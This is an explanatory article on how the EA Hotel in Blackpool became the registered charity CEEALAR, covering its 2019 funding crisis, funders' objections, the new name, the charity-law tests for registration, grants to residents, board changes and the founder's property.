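# From the EA Hotel to CEEALAR: renaming, UK charity registration and governance

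## The EA Hotel before registration and its funding shortage in 2019

The Centre for Enabling EA Learning & Research (CEEALAR) is a charity in Blackpool, a seaside resort in north-west England. It gives free or subsidised board and lodging to people who study or work on problems that the effective altruism movement considers important, including AI safety. It began in 2018 as the EA Hotel, the private project of Greg Colbourn, who had made money from cryptocurrency. The Charity Commission, the regulator for England and Wales, registered it under its present name on 3 June 2020.

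Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find and do what helps others most. Much of its research needs little more than a desk and an internet connection. Yet the movement had gathered around San Francisco, as the blogger Scott Alexander complained in Slate Star Codex's *Practically-A-Book Review* (2018), and rents there made it hard to run small, independent projects. Colbourn's solution was to house the people running them somewhere very cheap.

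### The 2018 plan

In *EA Hotel with free accommodation and board for two years*, posted on 4 June 2018 on the Effective Altruism Forum, the movement's main discussion site, Colbourn (2018) announced that he had bought a 17-bedroom hotel in Blackpool for £130,000. Guests would live there free for up to two years, with vegan meals, cleaning, laundry and a stipend of £30 a week. Excluding the price of the building, he estimated the annual cost per person at £5,700 with one person in each room, or about £4,000 if guests shared rooms and filled all 35 beds. He estimated that someone living frugally in London might need £15,000.

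In return, he asked guests only to pledge to work towards doing the most good they could, and perhaps to write a one-page progress report every three months. They would not have to write detailed grant applications. He liked the "slightly anarchic feel" and the "lack of formal structure", but added that such openness would be fair only while demand stayed low. Alexander argued that a spartan hotel in an unfashionable resort is harder to exploit than a cash grant with equally loose entry rules, because few people would move to Blackpool just for the free room.

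The arrangements for guests were informal, but in the same post Colbourn planned to hand the project to a charitable incorporated organisation (CIO). A CIO is a legal person, so it can own property, employ staff and sign contracts in its own name, and its trustees are generally not personally liable for what it does. *The essential trustee* (2018), the official guidance, describes trustees as the people who have "independent control over, and legal responsibility for" a charity's management. Colbourn chose the "foundation" version, in which only the trustees are members and can vote. According to the government's guidance *Charity types*, a CIO comes into existence only when the Charity Commission registers it, and it must then send the Commission accounts and an annual return every year, however small its income.

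His main reason was to make the hotel less dependent on him. He wanted more than one funder, for both stability and accountability, and a non-profit would give other donors an organisation to donate to. The CIO structure suited an operation that ran much like a business. He also meant to give the hotel to the charity, which would spare him tax on the capital gains he was spending.

The board was to have five members: Colbourn as founder, the hotel manager, a representative of the guests, and two outsiders. Colbourn had first considered excluding the manager and anyone staying for free, to avoid conflicts of interest, but then worried that a board of outsiders would lose touch with life in the building. A free stay of more than a month would need the agreement of at least four of the five members, including the manager and the guests' representative. The manager alone could approve shorter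 free stays. In the meantime, Colbourn was the de facto manager and a group of remote volunteers stood in as trustees, although the charity did not yet legally exist.

Colbourn would pay for the first year. He thought the next few years were also safe, provided cryptocurrency markets kept at least a third of their value. He warned that if reserves fell below about 12 months of running costs, the hotel might have to prioritize paying guests over those staying for free.

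### Running out of money

Alexander counted three residents in the first month or two, and by January 2019 about 20 people filled the building. That month the management opened a fundraiser to raise £130,000, to build a reserve covering 18 months of costs, or £300,000, to expand as well. By the autumn more than 50 people besides Colbourn had given about £36,000 in total, a little over a quarter of the lower target.

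An emergency appeal followed on 25 October. CEEALAR (2019), in *EA Hotel Fundraiser 5*, put running costs at about £5,700 a month and called the financial situation "pretty dire". (The forum account now bears the charity's name. The matching 2018 estimate is a coincidence, as it covered one person for a year.) The team had meant to wait until December, when many people in the movement decide on their donations, but could no longer afford to. Colbourn warned that he would probably soon give residents notice to start paying rent or leave from 1 December. He feared that each departure would raise the cost per head for those who stayed and drive more of them out.

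He still thought the hotel was the best marginal use of the movement's money, but giving more would now threaten his financial independence, and he was not ready to risk that. The founding plan had listed dependence on one donor as a risk, and that risk materialised sixteen months later.

Gregory Lewis, a regular on the forum, asked why the hotel had run out of money before its planned fundraiser, since a hotel's costs ought to be fairly steady. He also worried that it had spent scarce money on the derelict building next door. Colbourn replied that he had bought the building with his own funds. Another commenter, KevinO, pointed out that the fundraising page assumed costs of £5,000 a month, while actual spending had run at £5,700. Colbourn explained that the lower number came from earlier spending, that costs varied with occupancy, staff hours and repairs, and that he had failed to update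 the running total. He had considered paying the difference himself to hide the mistake.

The gap explains little of the shortage. Over the five months used to calculate the higher figure, it comes to £3,500, well under one month's costs, and Pablo Stafforini, another commenter, thought it too small to matter. It is more useful as evidence about financial controls, since one man kept the forecast, noticed the error late and could have hidden it by paying the difference himself. Donors learned of it because a reader compared two numbers and Colbourn chose to be frank.

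In response to the appeal, three readers announced gifts of about 1,000 each, at least one in dollars, and by 30 October the hotel had enough money to last until the end of the year. On 5 November it reported about £9,500 in new donations and about £4,000 in backdated payments from residents, and said its money would last about three months, until the beginning of February. It also revised its monthly cost down to about £5,100. The residents' payments probably account for most of that revision, because £4,000 spread over six months is nearly £670 a month. At the revised cost, the new donations would cover less than two months.

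The hotel already had an honour system that asked residents with an income, or with savings to last more than two years, to pay the cost price of their stay. Several commenters wanted to go further. Liam Donovan proposed charging everyone cost price by default and awarding "scholarships" by need and merit. The hotel replied that charging would drive away the people it existed for. It added that, under the charity structure then in preparation, anyone who paid less than the market rate, roughly double the cost price, would count as a beneficiary of the charity. Every resident would therefore have to apply for a grant, and its size would depend on need and merit. The plan for a charity was already moving the hotel towards the formal applications that Colbourn had been glad to do without in 2018.

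### The cost of having no charitable status

The application to the Commission was under way but was slower and more complicated than the team had expected, which they attributed to the project's unusual nature. They said registration might come by the end of 2019 at best.

One loss was Gift Aid, the UK scheme that lets a charity reclaim tax on gifts from individual taxpayers. Under the rules in *Claiming Gift Aid as a charity or CASC*, the charity receives 25p for every £1 given. Only a charity or amateur sports club recognised for tax purposes can claim it. If the whole £36,000 had come from eligible UK taxpayers, Gift Aid would have added £9,000, a little more than a month and a half of running costs. The actual loss was smaller because some donors lived abroad.

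The gifts that the hotel missed because it was not a registered charity are harder to count. The hotel knew of potential donors who were waiting for registration, and others looked for ways to give without losing tax relief. Richard Ngo, who planned to give, offered a donation swap. In such a swap, a donor in Britain gives to a registered charity that a donor in, say, Sweden wants to support, and claims the tax relief. The Swedish donor, who would get no relief for giving to either the charity or the hotel, sends the same sum to the hotel. The method depends on finding a partner with matching wishes and trusting that partner to pay.

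Peter Hurford suggested using a fiscal sponsor, an established charity that receives donations on behalf of a project without charitable status. The hotel had already asked around and replied that sponsors could hold the money, but could often pass it on only once the hotel had non-profit status, which it was not certain to get. Hurford was surprised, because in his experience of the United States and Canada a sponsored project did not need to be a non-profit itself.

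The lack of tax relief surely caused some of the shortage, but probably not most of it. When forum users discussed the slow fundraising earlier in 2019, one put it first on a list of reasons, along with the project's youth, the absence of published results and the wait for a grantmaker's decision. Another suggested that the people keenest on the hotel were those who hoped to live there, and that they had little money to give. A third thought that donors had found better charities. Of these problems, registration by itself could fix only the lack of tax relief.

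On 26 October, as part of its search for a large donor, the hotel offered a trustee's seat to a "value-aligned significant donor". It compared the idea, on a smaller scale, to Holden Karnofsky's seat on the board of the AI company OpenAI, which he took when the foundation he led made OpenAI a large grant. The offer fitted one aim of the 2018 plan, accountability to several funders, but fitted less well with another, the two seats for outsiders. Trustees are legally responsible for the whole charity, and in this one they would also vote on who stayed for free. A donor who gained a seat by funding the hotel during a crisis would have had a say in both, and the other trustees would have found it hard to treat that person as one vote among five.

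### The funders' objections

Either of two grantmakers within the movement could have ended the shortage with a single grant. One was the Long-Term Future Fund, which supports work on the long-run future of humanity. According to its *April 2019* (2019) report, the fund gave $875,150 to 21 grantees in its spring round. With Colbourn's permission, Oliver Habryka, one of the fund's managers, used the forum discussion of that round to publish the feedback he had sent on the hotel's application.

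Habryka was broadly in favour. He thought that a cheap safety net would let people take risks and propose unconventional ideas, and that the community should reward someone for doing what many people had said they wanted done. But he expected the hotel to attract young, dedicated residents looking for guidance, who would be easy targets for anyone seeking influence over them. He also feared that a group of people without jobs or grants elsewhere, living far from the movement's other centres, might drift into conflict with the rest of the movement. He had no sense that Colbourn wanted to take charge of the logistics, and he could not name a good candidate to do it instead. He thought the hotel was more likely to do net harm than most projects he had recommended, though unlikely to do great harm. He still leaned towards a grant that would cover a year's costs.

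Colbourn disputed that residents were isolated, saying that they averaged about 28 years old, read the same forums as everyone else and travelled to the movement's events. He largely agreed about management. He did not want to run the hotel long term, and setting up the charity and raising money were taking longer than he had expected. The interim manager, Toon Alfrink, worked part time and would leave within a couple of months. The hotel could not start recruiting a full-time successor because its funding was too insecure. Colbourn later said that Habryka's encouragement was largely why he had been optimistic about funding when he bought the building next door.

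Another comment in that discussion argued that the hotel's 2018 design made it a grantmaker, because it gave away something valuable. Loose vetting might then lead it to support people who did harm by accident, especially since harmful projects were likely to be over-represented among its applicants. A reply warned that a high bar for admission would ruin the safety net, because people who had criticised powerful institutions, or whose last project had failed, would no longer feel sure of a place.

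The other grantmaker was EA Grants, a programme of the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), one of the movement's central organisations. In the October appeal CEEALAR had mentioned "one or two sticking points" with the two funders. On 7 November Nicole Ross, who evaluated applications for EA Grants, explained in the comments, again with Colbourn's permission, why she was not keen to fund the hotel's general costs. She had doubts about its management, including its choice of guests and projects. She saw potential for trouble in a group living so closely together, and was concerned about how the hotel had handled a staffing issue. She also thought an excellent version of the hotel would have dealt better with the press, though she acknowledged that the situations had been very difficult.

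Colbourn wrote that management could always improve but had not been too bad, and he suspected that the disagreement over the choice of guests was philosophical. Any group that lives together may fall out, but universities house students communally and nobody calls that reckless. He could say little in public about the staffing issue, except that he believed he had handled it properly after taking advice from prominent members of the community. Neither side described the event, which makes this the least satisfactory part of the exchange for an outsider.

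He thought the complaint about the press "a little unfair". He said *The Economist* had found the hotel through Alexander's blog and published its article in September 2018 despite his request for more time. A reporter from *The Times* booked a phone call and then arrived at the door with a photographer. Afterwards he turned down about 20 media requests. Habryka had at first accused the hotel of courting publicity, but mostly withdrew the charge after hearing this.

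Julia Wise, also of CEA, objected to one part of Colbourn's defence, his suggestion that nobody had told him what to do better. She wrote that CEA had discussed all of these matters with him, and that only the week before she had named something she saw as a mistake. Colbourn replied that this concerned a missed meeting with a communications adviser, and Wise agreed that her point was about preparing for future press interest rather than about the 2018 stories. Colbourn would also have liked to be told plainly that a grant depended on how he resolved the staffing issue, but Wise thought that funders should not issue ultimatums about an applicant's staff. Avoiding ultimatums protects a project's independence, but it left Colbourn believing that he had settled a matter that still counted against him.

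The next day Wise clarified that she did not think anything had gone badly wrong at the hotel and had no objection to other donors supporting it. She said that most projects do not get EA Grants, and that readers should understand the refusal as "the default happened". This is plausible, since a commenter on the founding post had put the programme's rejection rate at 95%. Wise's explanation does not remove the three specific concerns Ross had given as her reasons, but it suggests that the refusal was not a verdict of misconduct.

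Some readers discussed shared living itself. Kirsten Horton, who posted as Khorton, saw less risk in a few friends renting a flat together than in strangers applying to a house with a social programme, because if a couple in the hotel broke up, both might well stay on. Lewis added that living with one's boss, employee or funder carries predictable risks. John Maxwell, who had lived at the hotel, said he had seen little drama and thought conferences could go wrong just as easily. Lewis's point is the most relevant to governance, because the 2018 plan would have put the manager and a guest on the board that decided who stayed.

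Ross had said that CEA would still help to find a good community and projects manager, and would consider paying towards the salary if the hotel found its general funding elsewhere. The hotel would not start hiring until it had six months of costs in hand, and it had three. Doubts about management therefore kept one funder away, while the lack of funds kept the hotel from hiring a manager who might have resolved those doubts, much as Colbourn had described to Habryka in the spring. On 20 December Ross wrote that CEA was still on standby. By August 2020 the hotel had general funding for a few months and was recruiting two managers with CEA's advice, but CEA was winding down EA Grants and could no longer help with the salary.

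## The new name and the application to become a charity

On 4 June 2018, Colbourn published his plan to turn the EA Hotel into a charity. Almost exactly two years later, on 3 June 2020, the Charity Commission registered it as the Centre for Enabling EA Learning & Research, charity number 1189768.

The team had hoped, at best, to finish by the end of 2019. By the end of January 2020 they were writing about a "reapplication" that had already been considerably delayed, so there had been at least one earlier attempt. They did not explain there what had happened to it, and the Commission's register shows only the successful registration. The Commission may have refused the first application, or the team may have withdrawn it to rewrite it. The team was changing the project to suit the application by 22 November 2019, when CEEALAR's *EA Hotel Fundraiser 7* announced new terms for residents and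 gave the bid for charitable status as the reason.

### The new name

CEEALAR announced its new name on the forum on 29 January 2020, two days after its last fundraising post as the EA Hotel. A CIO does not exist until the Commission registers it, so the project used the name for four months before it had a legal entity of its own.

In the announcement, CEEALAR admitted that the name was "a bit of a mouthful" but said that it described the charitable purposes better. The team added in the comments that they mainly wanted to make it immediately obvious that the project was a non-profit; people associate the word "hotel" with business. A lawyer they had consulted about the application liked the new name. The building remained the Athena Hotel, as it had been before Colbourn bought it.

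Most commenters were glad about the charity but disliked the name. One thought a name should have two or three main words, or at most four, and counted six in this one (with "EA" written out). The same person doubted that anyone could pronounce CEEALAR and complained that the acronym has a letter for "and" but none for "for". Another commenter scored the name on seven criteria meant for business names, giving it 1 for distinctiveness, brevity, spelling and room to extend, and 4 for appropriateness. "Athena Centre" got 4 for everything. A few people liked the sound of CEEALAR, and one thought it could be the name of a relative of Fëanor, an elf in Tolkien.

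The team answered some of these points. They said that dropping an E to make CEALAR would make the name too similar to CEA and would lose "Enabling", which they thought helped describe the work. They considered "Athena Centre" and similar ideas too generic. The first critic argued that a name need not describe anything, citing the careers charity 80,000 Hours, but withdrew the point after Colbourn replied that the Charity Commission had to be able to understand this one.

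He had no such answer to another suggestion, that the charity use one name with the Commission and another in public. The charity evaluator GiveWell, for example, is legally The Clear Fund, and few people know or care. A commenter named Jonas proposed using "Athena Hotel" in public whatever the legal name was. Otherwise, he thought, people would keep saying "EA Hotel", and the project would miss a chance to drop a name that carried some reputational risk. One reply, apparently from the team, said a separate public name was worth considering "down the line a bit".

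The team returned to the question of the name on 15 June 2021, when it posted *What should CEEALAR be called?* (CEEALAR, 2021). It had heard that the name was "not the best" and asked the forum for a better one. The building and the charity could have different names. The charity's name could not contain "hotel" and perhaps should not contain "EA", although the team did not say whether the first rule was its own or the Commission's. Suggestions included Centre for Altruists in Residence, Effective Hospitality and, for the building, Large Utilon Collider. The most popular answer was a joke, "The Organization Formerly Known as Centre for Enabling EA Learning & Research". One commenter objected that two names would only cause more confusion, and another had grown fond of CEEALAR, partly because remembering it correctly was rewarding.

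Nothing came of the thread. The charity's entry on the Charity Commission's public register, *Centre for Enabling EA Learning & Research*, still listed "No other names" after the accounts for 2023 arrived in September 2024. But Jonas was right about what people would say, and the charity itself ended up using "EA Hotel". It advertised an "AI Winter Season at EA Hotel" in September 2024 and an "Internship at the EA Hotel" in January 2025. In March 2025 it looked for an executive director of "CEEALAR (EA Hotel)".

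The new name was therefore useful mainly in the application, though it is unclear how much it helped there. One commenter suggested "The Athena Centre for EA Study", which would have given the Commission nearly as much information and been easier to remember.

### The tests for registration

Besides the name, the Commission had to consider the organisation's purposes. According to the Charity Commission's *What makes a charity (CC4)* (2013), the law requires a charity to exist "for charitable purposes only". Each purpose must fall within the descriptions in the Charities Act, such as advancing education, and must be for the public benefit. An organisation with one purpose that is not charitable cannot be a charity, even if its other purposes are charitable.

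The Charity Commission's *Public benefit* guidance divides public benefit into two aspects. Under the "benefit aspect", the purpose must be beneficial, and any resulting harm must not outweigh the good. Under the "public aspect", the purpose must benefit the public in general or a sufficient section of it, and any personal benefit to individuals must be no more than incidental.

Under the Charity Commission's *Public benefit rules for charities*, a personal benefit is incidental if it is "a necessary result or by-product" of carrying out the purpose, considering both the type and amount of benefit. ICAEW's *Registering a charity*, a guide from the chartered accountants' professional body, gives the example of a school, which cannot educate its pupils without benefiting them personally.

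The EA Hotel was an awkward case under the public aspect. It gave chosen people a room, meals, cleaning and £30 a week, which are very personal benefits. It had also developed to serve one movement. ICAEW explains that a sufficient section of the public has no minimum size, but that a restricted group will generally qualify if it is defined by a wide geographical area, a clear charitable need or a protected characteristic in equality law. Effective altruists as a group do not obviously meet any of these criteria. The team blamed the slow application on the project's unusual nature without going into detail, and these two problems are probably a large part of what they meant.

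Registering as a charity for the relief of poverty would in principle have been easier. Such charities generally need to meet only the benefit aspect of the public benefit requirement, and some of the hotel's residents had run out of money. But a poverty charity would have had to choose its residents because they were poor, and Colbourn wanted to choose them for their work. The charity's fields on the register include education and training, general charitable purposes and community development, but not the relief of poverty.

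### The three charitable objects

A charity's objects are the purposes stated in its governing document, and it may spend its money only on these. The Charity Commission's *Governing document* page for CEEALAR lists three objects.

The first is "to advance education, learning and research in all fields of academic study" by providing free or subsidised accommodation to the people doing it. The lodging is only a means of advancing education, so a free room is something like a university bursary. The resident gains from it, but the charity could not support the research in this way without housing the researcher. The room therefore counts as an incidental benefit, at least as long as the resident really is studying and the help is not extravagant. A cheap room in Blackpool with vegan meals is easier to defend as modest than a flat in London would be.

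The wording also deals with the problem of the movement by defining the beneficiaries by what they do, so that anyone in any academic field could in principle be one. None of the three objects mentions effective altruism. It appears only as two letters in the charity's name and in the register's description of the charity's activities, according to which it helps people who want to do the most good they can, "following the principles of Effective Altruism". The objects thus cover a much broader group than the charity actually serves. Work on AI safety and other existential risks had taken up about 45% of all the days that residents had spent at the hotel by November 2019, but AI safety needs no separate mention because it counts as study and research. So does the mathematics that one resident was learning in order to apply for economics doctorates.

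The second object is to help charities work better and waste less by promoting the study of how to use their resources efficiently. This is about the closest the document comes to effective altruism, whose followers spend much of their time comparing how much good different charities do with the same money. As worded, the object does not depend on the movement or on any philosophy.

The third object allows the charity to advance any other purposes that are "exclusively charitable" in the law of England and Wales and that the trustees choose from time to time. It does not specify what the charity will do. The Charity Commission's *Charitable purposes* guidance warns applicants that broad wording can have several meanings, not all of them charitable in law, but this object can hardly fail the rule against mixed purposes because it excludes everything that is not charitable. The trustees have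 wide discretion under it, but they could not use it to house someone merely because they thought the person's project was worthwhile.

The trustees still had to consider public benefit after registration. In CEEALAR's *Annual Report 2021/22* (2022) they confirmed that they had tried to ensure that the work had identifiable benefits to the public or a section of it, and they referred readers to the charity's "objectives" for details. CEEALAR's *Annual Report 2023/24* (2024) repeats the statement word for word. It is unclear whether "objectives" means the charitable objects, in which case the statement adds nothing to them, or the year's targets. Only one of those targets, that half of the residents should go on to develop careers focused on public benefit, is directly about the public. Either way, the statement does little to show that the benefit to residents is incidental, and the argument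 for that still depends mainly on the wording of the first object.

### From guests to grantees

For residents, the main change was that a cheap stay now counted as a grant. The charity had adopted the view of the forum commenter who called the hotel a grantmaker in spring 2019. CEEALAR describes free or subsidised accommodation, board and a moderate stipend as grants, and the register lists it as a charity that "makes grants to individuals".

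*EA Hotel Fundraiser 7* replaced the old honour system with an application in which people requested a level of subsidy based on their needs. Applicants also had to pass vetting under a Grant Making Policy. Payment would be optional for everyone for the first six weeks, because the team did not want to put off good candidates who were unsure how much they would value the hotel. One guest had said that he would have paid after six weeks but would have undervalued the hotel before that. After six weeks, anyone with a salary or two years' savings would have to pay at least £12 a day. The hotel still relied on residents to be honest about their means.

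Admission depended on merit as well as need, so a poor applicant with a weak project was not entitled to a room. This made the policy more like a scholarship than a means-tested benefit, which suited an educational charity.

Residents who paid less than the market rate were grantees rather than customers. CEEALAR put the market rate at roughly double the cost price. If hosting someone costs £12 a day, the market rate is about £24, so a resident who pays £12 receives a grant worth about £12 a day, even though the stay costs the charity nothing overall.

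A resident with a salary who stays for 26 weeks, paying nothing for the first six and £12 a day after that, pays £1,680 in total. The same stay would cost about £4,370 at the market rate, so the other £2,690 or so is a grant. The charity's net cost is much lower, at about £480, because it spends around £80 a week on hospitality for each resident and roughly breaks even once the resident starts paying. These figures are rough, since the market rate was only an estimate, but they show why the charity could not treat a paying resident as an ordinary customer. The test for incidental benefit depends on what the resident gains, and even a resident who paid cost price was paying well below the market rate.

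Not everyone used the word "subsidy" in this way. In the comments on the November appeal, one reader wrote that charities should pay their staff a living wage rather than leave the hotel to cover their living costs. The reader had in mind a resident who had worked for Rethink Priorities, a research organisation in the movement. The reply was that Rethink Priorities paid good salaries, and that its employees at the hotel paid cost price, so they received no subsidy. This was true in that the hotel lost no money on them, but under the structure the team had described a month earlier, they would still be beneficiaries of the charity.

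Registration also ended subsidies for effective altruists who earn to give, which means taking a well-paid job in order to donate much of the salary. The original plan had included them, and the EA Forum's *Centre for Enabling EA Learning & Research* page lists a March 2019 post in which the hotel invited them to come. When CEEALAR announced that it had become a charity, it said that ending these subsidies was the only change to what it offered.

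The announcement gave no reason, but the objects suggest one. A programmer who works for an ordinary company from a room in Blackpool is neither studying nor doing research in the sense of the first object. The programmer's donations may do a lot of good later, but a cheap room would mostly help the programmer save money. Because charging cost price counts as a subsidy, the programmer would now have to pay the full market rate, about £4,400 a year more than before on the 2019 figures. The rule seems to apply to what people do during their stay, not to their later plans. One resident in 2019 was teaching himself machine learning because he hoped to get a research job and earn to give, and his studies would still have qualified.

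By early 2025, CEEALAR had created a separate category of applicant, "patrons", whose work did not have to fit its charitable objects. Patrons paid the market rate, by then at least £30 a night, and the proceeds helped to support "grantees", whose work did have to fit. Both could apply for up to 90 days at first and extend to a maximum of 12 months, half the two years Colbourn had offered in 2018.

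The selection process had also become more formal. Managers, advisers and trustees assessed grantees on the strength of their planned work and how much difference a place would make to them. CEA's community health team, which deals with interpersonal problems in the movement, helped vet all applicants. This vetting, which the tests for registration did not require, was closer to a response to CEA's own complaint in 2019, when doubts about the choice of guests were among its reasons for not funding the hotel.

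## Trustees, directors, staff and the founder's property

CEEALAR's trustees help decide which applicants get a room, and they also appoint new trustees. They appoint the board because Colbourn, in 2018, chose the "foundation" form of CIO, which gives votes only to trustees and not to residents, staff or donors. In an "association" CIO, a wider membership votes on the biggest decisions and usually appoints some or all of the trustees.

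### Who can appoint or remove a trustee

The Charity Commission's register page, *Governing document Centre for Enabling EA Learning & Research*, classes CEEALAR as a foundation CIO but gives only the objects from its constitution. The best guide to the rest is the Commission's template, *Constitution of a Charitable Incorporated Organisation*. CEEALAR registered three years before the current edition (2023) came out, so it probably used the 2016 edition. Founders must stay close to the template, but they can choose between options and add clauses, so CEEALAR's rules may differ in places.

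Under the 2023 template, the constitution names the first trustees. After that, the sitting trustees appoint new ones by resolution at a meeting, taking account of the skills the charity needs. The Charity Commission considers fixed terms good practice and suggests three years, but a charity may appoint trustees for life or until they retire.

Removing a trustee is harder. Trustees leave if they resign, die, become incapable or lose their legal eligibility. The other trustees can vote someone out only for missing every meeting for six months without permission. A charity can add a wider power of removal, but it has to explain to the Commission why it wants this power and what safeguards it will have.

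If CEEALAR adopted the template unchanged for its board of three, the other two trustees could outvote Colbourn on ordinary business and replace him as chair at any time. They could not remove him from the board as long as he attended meetings and remained eligible. Nor could they give themselves that power if he voted against it, because changing the constitution at a meeting takes 75% of the votes cast, and two votes out of three is 67%. Each of the other trustees would have the same protection, and any of the three could block a merger or the closure of the charity. Fixed terms would be the simplest way to avoid this, since the other trustees could decline to renew a colleague's term.

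The template also recommends a minimum of three trustees. If a board falls below its minimum, the remaining trustees can only call a meeting or appoint someone new, so a board of exactly three would be restricted in this way if one trustee left.

### The board since 2020

The charity's first three trustees were Colbourn, Florent Berthet and Peter Alexander Cooper, known as Sasha. Colbourn had planned in 2018 to have five. According to CEEALAR's *Our Team*, Berthet co-founded EA France and founded and directed an alternative school in Lyon. Cooper has been involved in effective altruism since it began and works as a software developer for Founders Pledge, a charity that encourages entrepreneurs to give.

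The seats planned for the hotel manager and a guest representative had been dropped. The manager's seat may have gone because the template bars the charity from employing a trustee unless the Commission or a court agrees. That rule does not account for the loss of the guest seat, since a minority of the trustees may be beneficiaries. Without these two seats, the board relied mainly on Colbourn, the trustee who also ran the hotel, to keep it informed about life in the building.

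The three served together for almost three and a half years. Before the board changed, it advertised for new unpaid members who could spend about two hours a week assessing applications from would-be residents, hiring and appraising managers, and reviewing budgets. It hoped to find people with experience in fields such as accounting, law, finance or human resources, and admitted that its existing trustees were short of time and specialist experience.

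Two academics, Dušan Nešić and Kyle Smith, joined on 21 November 2023, and Berthet and Cooper stepped down the same month. Nešić is a professor of finance and economics at Emlyon Business School and the founder of EA Serbia. Smith is an assistant professor of accounting at Mississippi State University who specialises in non-profit accounting, including how donors use charities' accounts. This is useful experience for a charity whose founder had once maintained its forecasts alone.

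The board lost continuity when two of its three trustees changed at once, leaving Colbourn as the only one who had served for the charity's first three years. Berthet and Cooper stayed on as advisers, which helps, but they have no vote. Neither new trustee seems to live near Blackpool, so they must rely heavily on what Colbourn and the staff tell them.

The register still listed the same three people in June 2026, with Colbourn as chair. The Charity Commission's *Trustees Centre for Enabling EA Learning & Research* page dates his appointment to 3 June 2020, the day the charity came into existence. If CEEALAR followed the template's suggestion of staggered first terms of two, three and four years, Colbourn would have needed reappointment by June 2024 at the latest. The page gives only the 2020 date, which could mean that he has no fixed term, or just that the register leaves out renewals.

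### From hotel manager to executive director

In the 2018 plan, one manager would live on site and handle the administration, money, shopping, cooking, cleaning, laundry, events and morale, with part-time help. The pay was £20,000 a year plus free living expenses. Colbourn foresaw that he might not find one person suited to all of this, and suggested splitting the job between a "community manager" who dealt with people and an "operations manager" who worked behind the scenes.

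The hotel had adopted that split by November 2019, when Denisa Pop was its interim project and community manager. CEEALAR described her role as advising guests on their work, interviewing applicants by video, helping the trustees and advisers vet them, keeping up morale and, with the operations manager, dealing with conflicts. Much of this was work that funders had doubted the hotel could do well.

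In August 2020, two months after registration, Colbourn was recruiting for both posts at about £21,500 a year pro rata, "including free accommodation and food". If that figure included board and lodging, as the wording suggests, the offer was worth less than the one in the 2018 plan. Another advertisement after the renaming offered £20,000 to £25,000 for 25 hours a week, plus food and a room, but only on a three-month contract that the charity might extend if it had the money. Good managers can find longer contracts, and the job still required a move to Blackpool.

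Direct wages rose 46%, from £57,039 in the year to October 2022 to £83,469 the following year, according to accounts reproduced in *Centre for Enabling EA Learning & Research*, the charity's page on the Open Charities website. Total spending rose by about 48%, so wages stayed at about 43% of it.

None of this money went to Colbourn. He was unpaid as executive director from the start, working closer to full time in the first year or so and part time after that. Before the new trustees arrived in 2023, the board hoped to hire a paid director within six months if funds allowed. It took at least 20 months, until Attila Ujvari became full-time, salaried executive director in July 2025. Colbourn remained chair. Ujvari had led healthcare and human-resources teams for the US Army and later worked in operations, in product management and at a youth charity. His first tasks included making the charity's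 finance, staffing and IT systems more professional.

Before July 2025, Colbourn directed the managers and chaired the board that was supposed to supervise him. The other two trustees could outvote him, and the board planned to check in with the managers every six weeks, but a manager with a complaint about Colbourn would have had to take it to a board he chaired. The director is now an employee without a seat on the board, so the trustees can set his targets and pay, or dismiss him if necessary, without his vote, and staff can take complaints about him to someone else.

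The change probably also had a legal reason. Under the template, the charity would have needed permission from the Commission or a court to pay Colbourn a director's salary while he was a trustee. Once it wanted a paid director, it was easier to hire someone who was not on the board.

The separation does less to limit Colbourn's influence as founder. Ujvari answers to a board chaired by Colbourn, his predecessor, and would need the support of both other trustees to reverse one of Colbourn's decisions if Colbourn objected. They are part-time volunteers who joined a project that Colbourn had already run for five years. They may well be willing to overrule him, but the new structure, like the old one, depends on their doing so.

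### Conflicts of interest

Under charity law, trustees may not benefit from their charity unless its constitution or some other legal authority expressly allows it. The rule also covers a trustee's close relatives and business partners, and organisations the trustee controls. Even when a benefit is allowed, it must be in the charity's interests.

Under the template, a trustee with a personal interest in a decision must declare the interest, leave the discussion and not vote, and does not count towards the quorum. The quorum for a board of three is two, so if Colbourn withdrew, Nešić and Smith would both have to attend and, in practice, agree. If a conflicted trustee votes anyway, the decision can stand as long as enough other trustees supported it, but the conflicted trustee cannot keep the benefit.

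A trustee may have a conflict of interest that doesn't involve money, such as loyalty to another organisation or to a friend who has applied for a room. Everyone on CEEALAR's board, past and present, has come from the effective altruism movement, which is small, so these conflicts are probably more common than financial ones. The Charity Commission's *Governance Centre for Enabling EA Learning & Research* page lists a policy on trustees' conflicts of interest but doesn't show how often the trustees have used it.

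According to the Charity Commission's *Centre for Enabling EA Learning & Research* entry for the year to October 2024, no trustee received any pay or benefit from the charity. Colbourn's interest was mainly in property, and the charity benefited more from him than he did from it.

### 34 and 36 York Street

The original hotel is 36 York Street. Colbourn bought the derelict hotel next door, number 34, for £47,000 in 2019, shortly before the EA Hotel ran out of money. Beyond the question of whose money it was, Gregory Lewis objected on the forum that the purchase added no rooms, only the option to add them after further spending. He thought this was a poor use of capital when reserves were scarce.

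Colbourn replied that the building had come up at auction, so he could not choose the timing. If the hotel succeeded, the wall between the buildings could be knocked through and one kitchen could serve both. If it failed, he would still own a cheap property that might rise in value over five to ten years. He conceded that donating the money to the hotel might have done more good. At that autumn's running costs, £47,000 would have kept it open for about eight months.

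The renovation took until spring 2023 and raised the number of grantees the charity could house at once from 14–18 to around 30. In August 2023 Colbourn still owned number 34 and planned to give it to the charity by the end of October. He had done so by August 2024, according to CEEALAR's *Annual Report 2022/23*.

Lewis's doubt about paying for capacity before securing money to use it looks fairly well founded. In the year to October 2024, average occupancy was 56% against a target of 80%, which CEEALAR blamed partly on a lack of funds for some of the year. CEEALAR had room for 30 people, so average occupancy was about 17, roughly the number the first building could hold. But occupancy had been around 80% for much of 2023, so one poor year does not show that the second building was a mistake.

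Until the gift, Colbourn chaired the charity and owned a building it was planning to expand into. The template would have let him charge a reasonable rent if he stayed out of the discussion. The accounts for 2022/23 have no line for rent, so he seems to have charged nothing. Selling the building to the charity would have needed permission from the Commission or a court.

A gift avoids that problem, but the other trustees still had to decide whether the charity should accept a second building with its own heating bills and repairs. They also had to keep the charity's spending separate from the owner's. The 2022/23 accounts list £22,056 for repairs and maintenance without splitting it by building. If any of it was spent on number 34, the charity was improving property that its chair owned at the time, though the charity later received the benefit.

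Number 36 is less well documented. The balance sheets for October 2022 and October 2023 both include buildings worth £135,000. Colbourn still owned number 34 in August 2023, and apparently for some time after, so the figure must exclude it and almost certainly represents number 36, for which he had paid £130,000. The charity recorded the whole amount as a gain in value, with no purchase cost, which is consistent with the gift he had promised in 2018.

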